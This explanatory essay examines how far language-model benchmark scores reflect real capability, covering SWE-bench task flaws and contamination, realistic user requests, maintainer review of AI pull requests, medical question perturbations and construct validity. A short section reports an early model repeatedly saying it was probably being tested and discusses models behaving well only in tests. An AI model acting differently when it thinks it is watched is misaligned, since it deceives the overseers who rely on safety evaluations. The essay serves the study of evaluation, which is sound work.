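OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. Ninety-three software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left out too much. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. The new set contains fewer time-consuming tasks, but scores also rose among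 tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to the developers' own solution. For example, one test requires a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't request. The flaws are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with. Even so, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500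 tasks.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, varying its approach over 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description. On one task, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter, "edit_only", that a later version of the software had introduced. The hidden tests required this parameter, although the issue did not specify it.

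Contamination helps most on the flawed tasks, because a model that has memorized the published fix can meet requirements the task doesn't state. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, failing about 25 tasks. Even if all 25 were among the 82 flawed tasks, the model would have passed 57 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Some of those tasks' tests may accept a natural guess at the missing requirements, but memorized fixes probably explain part of the score.

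OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to footnotes in model announcements where OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge signs of memorisation on the benchmark.

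Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, and *Vibe Coding* treats the 15-point gap from the model's SWE-bench Verified score as a measure of inflated scores. But the newer benchmark also has longer tasks in more programming languages, and some of its tests reject correct solutions while others accept incomplete ones.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on SWE-bench Verified, changing the text and code while keeping each program's behaviour and its bug. They reworded the issues, reordered the code within files, rewrote the code near each bug, and renamed files and functions, so that a component called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". Four models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points fewer tasks. Renaming lowered scores the most.

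The disguise could have made the tasks harder for any programmer, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to tasks created after the models' release. The models took more steps on the disguised versions, but their scores didn't fall. The drop on SWE-bench Verified therefore seems to come mainly from familiarity with the original code, which could be familiarity with the fixes themselves or with the projects in general. General knowledge of a well-known project helps people who work on it, but not a company whose code is private.

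### Requests as users write them

Even a clean set of SWE-bench issues would differ from what most users type. In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrote benchmark issues to resemble the messages developers send to coding assistants. They reported that public benchmarks overstate ability under such conditions by more than 50% in some cases. The rewriting changed both the content and the style of requests, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

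In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 opening requests from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, which are models that can read files, edit code and run programs. In 88% of the requests, the developer did little more than state the problem, compared with 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They then rewrote 381 issues from the two benchmarks in the style of the real requests and kept the same hidden tests. All seven models solved fewer tasks, and their scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points, with an average drop of 6.4.

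Casual wording by itself had no consistent effect, and neither did leaving out the steps that reproduce a bug or the details of the user's computer. Leaving out the desired behaviour, meaning what the program should do instead, lowered the average solve rate on bug-fixing tasks by 8.0 points for the four models in this part of the study.

The hidden tests may cause some of that loss by rejecting acceptable solutions. Suppose a user reports only that a program crashes when a file is empty. A programmer could make it show an error message or return an empty result. The user may be happy with either, but the tests accept only the one the original developers chose. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to read the failed solutions and judge whether they satisfy the shorter request. Kim and colleagues also didn't test the strongest coding models of the time, which may be better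 at inferring what a user wants.

A model can also ask the user for missing information. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the issues in SWE-bench Verified and then play a user who knew the full text. The models rarely asked questions unless the prompt required it. When the prompt did, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These figures may be slightly high, because the simulated user could also tell the model which files to edit.

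Asking questions at the start is not enough if the user keeps adding requirements. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks from three benchmarks and had a language model play a terse senior developer. The simulated developer begins with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements one at a time. The final tests are the same as in the original tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

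| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements added in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.8 |

With 75 tasks, the margin of error on a single score near 50% is about 11 points. The drops for the two strongest models are therefore too large to be chance, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be due to chance. The developer's manner explains little of the loss, since Claude Opus 4.8 still solved only 29.3% of the tasks with a more neutral simulated user who gave the requirements when asked.

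Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failures. About a third of the labels were for requirements the agent had forgotten, and another third were for ordinary programming mistakes. Another 12% were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a fault in the benchmark. A human developer would probably have noticed many of the forgotten requirements and complained, so the drop in practice may be smaller than the measured one.

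### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of a software project may reject code that passes its tests. In most public projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

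The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model accepted as often as the human developers would score 100%. The models' adjusted scores were still about 24 points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

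Some of the rejected changes only broke the project's conventions or contained needlessly long code. Others didn't fix the problem or broke another part of the program, and the tests had missed these failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds evidence that tests miss such failures. It used stricter tests, including some its system designed to catch plausible but wrong solutions. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submitted changes, about one in five, and lowered the top five agents' scores by an average of 14.56 points.

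METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after the first review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists criteria for a good solution and marks some as blockers, which a solution must satisfy to get any credit. Programs check most of what can be checked mechanically, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

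One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning would be sent. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. Another maintainer might have accepted it, given that METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the fixes that projects had already accepted.

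Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, puts more weight on what users expect but don't state. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, a good solution fixes both. The table compares percentage scores on this version and the previous one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
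| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

The two leading models lost about 10 points each, and the others lost between 19 and 27. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models in Cognition's comparison. Models with similar scores on one version therefore scored very differently on the other, but the comparison doesn't show why. The new tasks have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, so a model might lose points by misjudging the user's wishes or by making a mistake in a longer piece of work.

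Benchmarks made of new tasks can avoid contamination and still give very different results. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that engineers had written for 87 public projects. The solutions had never been published, and most of the tasks remain private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 32% and 34%. On DeepSWE, another collection of newly written tasks, the same three models scored between 71% and 73%.

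DeepSeek's scores on two sets of tasks with unpublished fixes differ by almost 40 points, a gap that memory of published fixes can't easily explain. The choice of tasks and the grading are more likely causes. Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately kept tasks that current models found difficult, and they give partial credit, while DeepSWE counts only complete solutions. The models also worked with different tools in the two tests. Developers can't tell from either score how often a model will succeed on their own code.

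### Medical exams and medical conversations

In medicine, test questions differ even more from users' problems. In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

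All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points and OpenAI's o3-mini 16, while Llama 3.3 70B lost 38. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost between 26 and 37. With 68 questions, each question accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so DeepSeek-R1's drop means it got six fewer right.

A doctor who knows the right treatment should notice that it is missing from the list. The large drops suggest that several models had relied partly on recognising a familiar option. But the new format also makes the task harder, because a solver can no longer choose the best option without being sure of it and has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. Giving both versions to doctors would show how much of the drop to expect from the format alone.

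Patients don't describe their symptoms the way exam questions do, and they don't choose from a list of answers. Andrew Bean and colleagues studied this in a randomised experiment, first released in 2025, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about a medical situation and had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten situations and agreed on the right level of care for each. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

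When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The problem was evidently communication rather than a lack of medical knowledge. Participants often left out details the model needed, and they didn't always adopt its correct suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

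An altered exam question can't detect this kind of failure, because no patient is involved. Random assignment gives good evidence that access to these models did not help the participants, but it doesn't show what would happen with people who are actually ill, who know their own symptoms and have more reason to ask further questions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

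Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants and poorly predicted where people would fail. This is a reason to be cautious about software benchmarks with simulated users, such as SWE-INTERACT, because a simulated developer may be more consistent than a human or may omit a requirement that a human would have insisted on.

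### When a model recognises a test

In safety tests, the test situation can itself be a distribution shift. Developers check, for example, whether a model will deceive its users or sabotage its work when it has the chance. If the model can tell that a situation is artificial, it may behave well there and differently in real use, so good results are weaker evidence of what it will do after release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, describes preliminary tests of an early version by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model stated so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's behaviour without many more experiments. Rewording the scenarios would not solve this problem if every version still looked like a test. Evaluators would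 need scenarios that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence from ordinary use itself.

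## What a score or a drop says about capability

A 95% score on GSM8K shows that a model can do grade-school arithmetic only if three assumptions hold. The model's answers must not depend on having seen the questions before, the questions must be a fair sample of grade-school arithmetic problems, and no shortcut that fails on other problems can produce the right answers. Different perturbations test different assumptions.

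| Premise | What would make it false | Changes that test it |
|---|---|---|
| The score doesn't depend on familiar questions | Contamination, or repeated tuning against the test | New test sets, new names and numbers |
| The questions are a fair sample | Other problems are longer, messier or full of irrelevant facts | Rewording, extra steps, distractors, requests from real users |
| No shortcut gives the right answers | Surface cues or a memorised method are enough | Distractors, hard perturbations, altered riddles, changed rules |

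A drop in score shows that a model lacks an ability only if a solver with that ability would have answered the altered questions correctly. That condition fails when a distractor is ambiguous, and it can fail when the mathematics is harder, the answer format is unreadable or the output limit is too low. To rule out these explanations, researchers need controls rather than further perturbations. For example, they could have people answer the same questions, raise the output limit or give the model a calculator.

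### Construct validity

In the social sciences, a construct is a quantity that researchers can't measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as constructs and benchmarks as imperfect indicators of them. If MATH and AIME both measure mathematical reasoning, scores on the two should correlate across models (convergent validity). They should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).

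Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt ranked 61 models before and after giving every model the same preparation. Both times, the rankings from two mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other only slightly more than rankings from benchmarks in general did. The comparison is rough, but much of what the mathematics tests measure is probably general ability, which tends to rise with a model's size.

The simplest mathematical version of this idea is the latent factor model. It gives the score of model i on test j as

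xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼθᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where θᵢ is the model's ability, aⱼ is how easy the test is, bⱼ is how strongly the test reflects the ability, and eᵢⱼ is everything peculiar to that model on that test, including memorised answers and luck. If the original questions (j = 0) and their variants (j = 1) reflect the ability equally strongly, the model's drop is

(a₀ − a₁) + (eᵢ₀ − eᵢ₁).

Comparing models can show how much of a drop comes from added difficulty, if that difficulty lowers every model's score equally. If most models lose about 2 points and one loses 12, the other 10 points must then come from something peculiar to that model. But harder questions often lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, and if every model has memorised the original questions to the same degree, the resulting drop looks like added difficulty.

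In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark makers justify treating a score as evidence of what the benchmark is meant to measure. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles, published at six leading conferences up to 2024, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out most of those, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. One expert answered the same set of questions about each article. On a sample of 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

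About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had an uncontested definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

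Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers precisely define what they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose a representative sample of tasks, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. They use AIME to show why sampling matters. Contestants take it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a score on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. They also advise including reworded versions of questions, which would make perturbation a routine part of a benchmark.

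Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K and judge the benchmark generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They suggest accepting unevaluated expressions such as (48 / 6) × 4 − 11 as answers, so that arithmetic slips don't count as failures of reasoning. They are more doubtful about extending the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", because GSM8K also tests reading comprehension and nobody has measured how much each skill contributes.

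### Fragility as a sign of pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that a model whose answer depends on the names in a problem can't be working from the problem's structure alone, and they take this as a sign of pattern matching. They think models can match fairly abstract steps from their training data as well as repeat text, but that this still falls short of formal reasoning, which would let a solver break an unfamiliar problem into parts and combine known steps to reach a new goal. They cite one study in which models did better on material that was more frequent in training, and another in which whole stretches of a calculation had appeared in the training data far more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong.

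Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist whose group created Mystery Blocksworld, argued in 2024 that language models do a kind of approximate retrieval that people can mistake for reasoning. On this view, GPT-4 failed nearly all the disguised planning problems because the new names made it harder to retrieve a similar problem. Retrieval would also explain why some wrong answers are the correct answers to older problems, as when o1 gave 12 hours for a boat trip that takes 2.

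It is hard to say what "pattern matching" excludes. Ye and colleagues trained a small model that could solve most problems that were longer than any in its training data and shared no solution template with those problems. If combining familiar steps in a new arrangement counts as pattern matching, the term covers much of what people ordinarily call reasoning. The pattern-matching hypothesis is testable only if its supporters say in advance which altered problems a pattern matcher would fail. Letter analogies in a shuffled alphabet would have been a natural choice, but GPT-5.4 now solves nearly all of them.

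### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge or ability a person has, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, and a knowledgeable student who panics performs badly despite having it. Both examples come from *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf. They observe that psychologists use the distinction to discount failures as well as successes, while researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to discount successes.

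A model can fail a task despite having the ability it tests. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which draws on Millière and Rathkopf, attributes such failures to side demands of the task, limits on computation or interference between mechanisms inside the model. Its main example is the once-common failure to count the r's in "strawberry". The word may reach a model as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters. The failure then seems to come more from how the model receives the word than from poor reasoning.

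Side demands may also distort comparisons between models. Young children often fail psychological tests because of the instructions or format, not because they lack the ability being tested. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that such demands similarly hurt weaker models more. That would fit the results in *Brittlebench*, where stray padding hurt the smallest Llama model far more than the larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way round the problem, which is to look at the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. These can show that a base model favours the right answer on a test of beliefs even if it can't reply in the required format.

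This defence could excuse any failure unless someone tests it by removing the supposed obstacle and measuring accuracy again. When GPT-4 could run code to do its counting, it solved letter analogies in unfamiliar alphabets about as well as people did, and Phi-2's drop on new numbers disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic. In both cases the model had failed at execution. By contrast, telling o1 to take altered puzzles literally helped only a little. People who use a model without these aids still get wrong answers, even if the model has the underlying competence.

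### How people cope with altered problems

People's reasoning also depends on content. In a test that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, and most adults get it wrong. In another version with the same logic, the cards stand for drinkers and show "beer", "cola", "22 years old" and "16 years old", and the rule forbids under-age drinking. Most people see at once that they need to turn over "beer" and "16 years old".

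*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday problems about cause and effect, including pairs that differ by a single word that changes the correct answer. Some of these substitutions made both people and models much less accurate, so doing well on one problem did not guarantee doing well on another that seemed to need the same knowledge. Human accuracy was fairly low overall, and some participants may have been guessing or not paying attention. Even if people and models fail on the same questions, they may do so for different reasons.

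On other tasks, people have been much steadier than models. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the reader must work out what "it" refers to. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) found that when the sentences were altered, people's answers changed significantly less than those of the language models of the time. Fine-tuning on many similar examples made the models more accurate and more stable, but people didn't need this practice. People also did much better than models on the altered riddles used by Fascendini and colleagues.

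Unless people don't reason, these results show that reasoning doesn't require perfect invariance. But they don't excuse a model that fails far more often than people on the same questions. A fair comparison also needs similar conditions, including the time allowed. People in experiments often receive instructions and practice trials, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, while models may get only the question. *Reasoning or Reciting?* hypothesizes, without measuring it, that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules when hurried but could apply the rules reliably with enough time to think and revise.

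### Claims about a stated range of problems

Definitions of reasoning differ, though both sides of this dispute treat it as a single thing that a model either has or lacks. Quanta Magazine describes the basic procedure as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Mirzadeh and colleagues add that the goal must be new to the solver. A model that applies a well-practised method to new numbers reasons under the first definition but arguably not under the second, so no experiment with new numbers can settle whether it reasons.

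An experiment can test a narrower claim, such as that a model solves at least 95% of English word problems with two to eight steps, whole numbers below 1,000 and no irrelevant statements. This claim specifies the inputs and the required accuracy, so a test could show it to be false. Hardt also claims less by preferring rankings to absolute scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) observes that when models reach the top of a benchmark, the task counts as solved only if the benchmark was valid. The stronger models that Singh and colleagues tested remained highly accurate on GSM8K problems with new names and numbers. This is good evidence that they had nearly solved grade-school problems of this style, but weak evidence about less similar problems.

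The drawback is that users rarely stay within a stated range. Someone choosing a model for a new job wants to know how it will handle problems that nobody has listed. In his 2019 essay *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, argued that intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, as distinct from skill at a particular task. He would judge a system by how efficiently it turns limited experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. A developer can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score alone is little evidence of how a system would cope with something new.

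Suppose one model reaches 90% on a new type of puzzle after ten examples and another needs ten thousand. A benchmark run afterwards will give both the same score, even though the first is far better at learning. Perturbation benchmarks don't detect this difference either. They measure how far a skill extends, which is more informative than a single score, but a broad skill may come from training on variants. To measure how well a model learns, researchers must know what it has already seen, and for commercial models they usually don't. Testing a model on an invented rule explained in the prompt, such as a made-up alphabet, comes closer to measuring learning because little in the training data can match the rule exactly, though the model may still have practised similar tasks.

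### What one failure or many successes can establish

A single valid failure refutes a claim of invariance, such as "this model's answers never depend on the names in a problem". A failure is valid only if the variant has a correct answer and only one sensible reading, and the model has enough space to reply. The error should also recur more often on the variant than on the original. No number of solved variants can prove the claim, because there are always others that nobody has tried.

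In practice, most users would accept "hardly ever" in place of "never", and a single failure doesn't refute that. If a model solves n independent variants without an error, its true error rate p is unlikely to be higher than the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is roughly 3/n. After 300 straight successes, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit applies only to variants that come from the same procedure. GPT-4o coped well with new names, new numbers and an extra clause, but did far worse on GSM-NoOp. Although ambiguous wording may account for much of that drop, the other results could not have predicted it.

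To show that a model can do something at all, one solution is enough, provided the model can't have copied or guessed it. A failure doesn't show that the model is incapable, because it may be only a slip. The OpenAI model that solved an open research problem in May 2026 could not have found the finished solution in its training data. If the same model failed an altered riddle, that would be evidence that it is inconsistent, but it would still have solved the research problem. Many disputes about fragile models confuse whether a model can ever do a task with whether it does so consistently, with one side citing the hardest problems a model has solved and the other citing the easiest ones it has failed.

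### How long findings last

A failure is also evidence only about the models tested. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They used the original set-ups and fitted a trend for how each effect changed with the models' release dates. If no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026, they classified the finding as expired.

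By this measure, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Most had expired or weakened within 15 months of publication. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired, compared with 17 of the other 41, but with only nine reasoning findings, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A finding can be "expired" while some of the effect remains. An original drop of 30 points would expire at 6 points, which could still matter to a user. The verdict also follows a trend across models, so the effect can still be strong in some of them.

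Several of the findings that Queen and Zou describe involve perturbation. The clearest is that models failed at arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases, where the rules of a familiar task change. That finding no longer holds. Models also no longer have difficulty finding facts in the middle of long texts, a problem that concerned where a fact appears and tested reading more than reasoning. The reversal curse has weakened but not disappeared. A model with this problem can, for example, name a celebrity's mother but can't name the celebrity when asked about the mother's famous child. Models' failure at counting letters, which no longer holds either, involves no comparison between an original question and a changed one.

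Models could stop making known mistakes because they have improved in general. More capable models make fewer slips in long calculations and can check their own work, which should help with unfamiliar number bases even if no developer had that test in mind. But developers also had good reason to fix widely mocked mistakes, and they could have trained models on the published questions or on thousands of similar ones. Repeating the original experiment can't separate these explanations, because models would do well on the published test under either one.

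New tests of the same weakness would help show why a model has improved. A model that has memorised a few published examples should fail when the words, number bases or rules change again. One that has practised a whole family of tasks should pass new tests from that family but do no better on related weaknesses that nobody has publicised. A model that has improved broadly should do better on those too. The reversal curse has been well known since 2023 and persists in weaker form, which suggests that publicity alone isn't enough to remove a failure. But it may be unusually hard to train away, because it affects any fact that a model has learned in only one direction.

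Because publication is slow, a newly published score may describe an old model. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the models had been out for a median of 474 days when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications covered models at least a year old. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes an April 2026 paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI" in general but tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A reader who wants to know what current models can do should therefore check which models a study tested before looking at the size of the drop.
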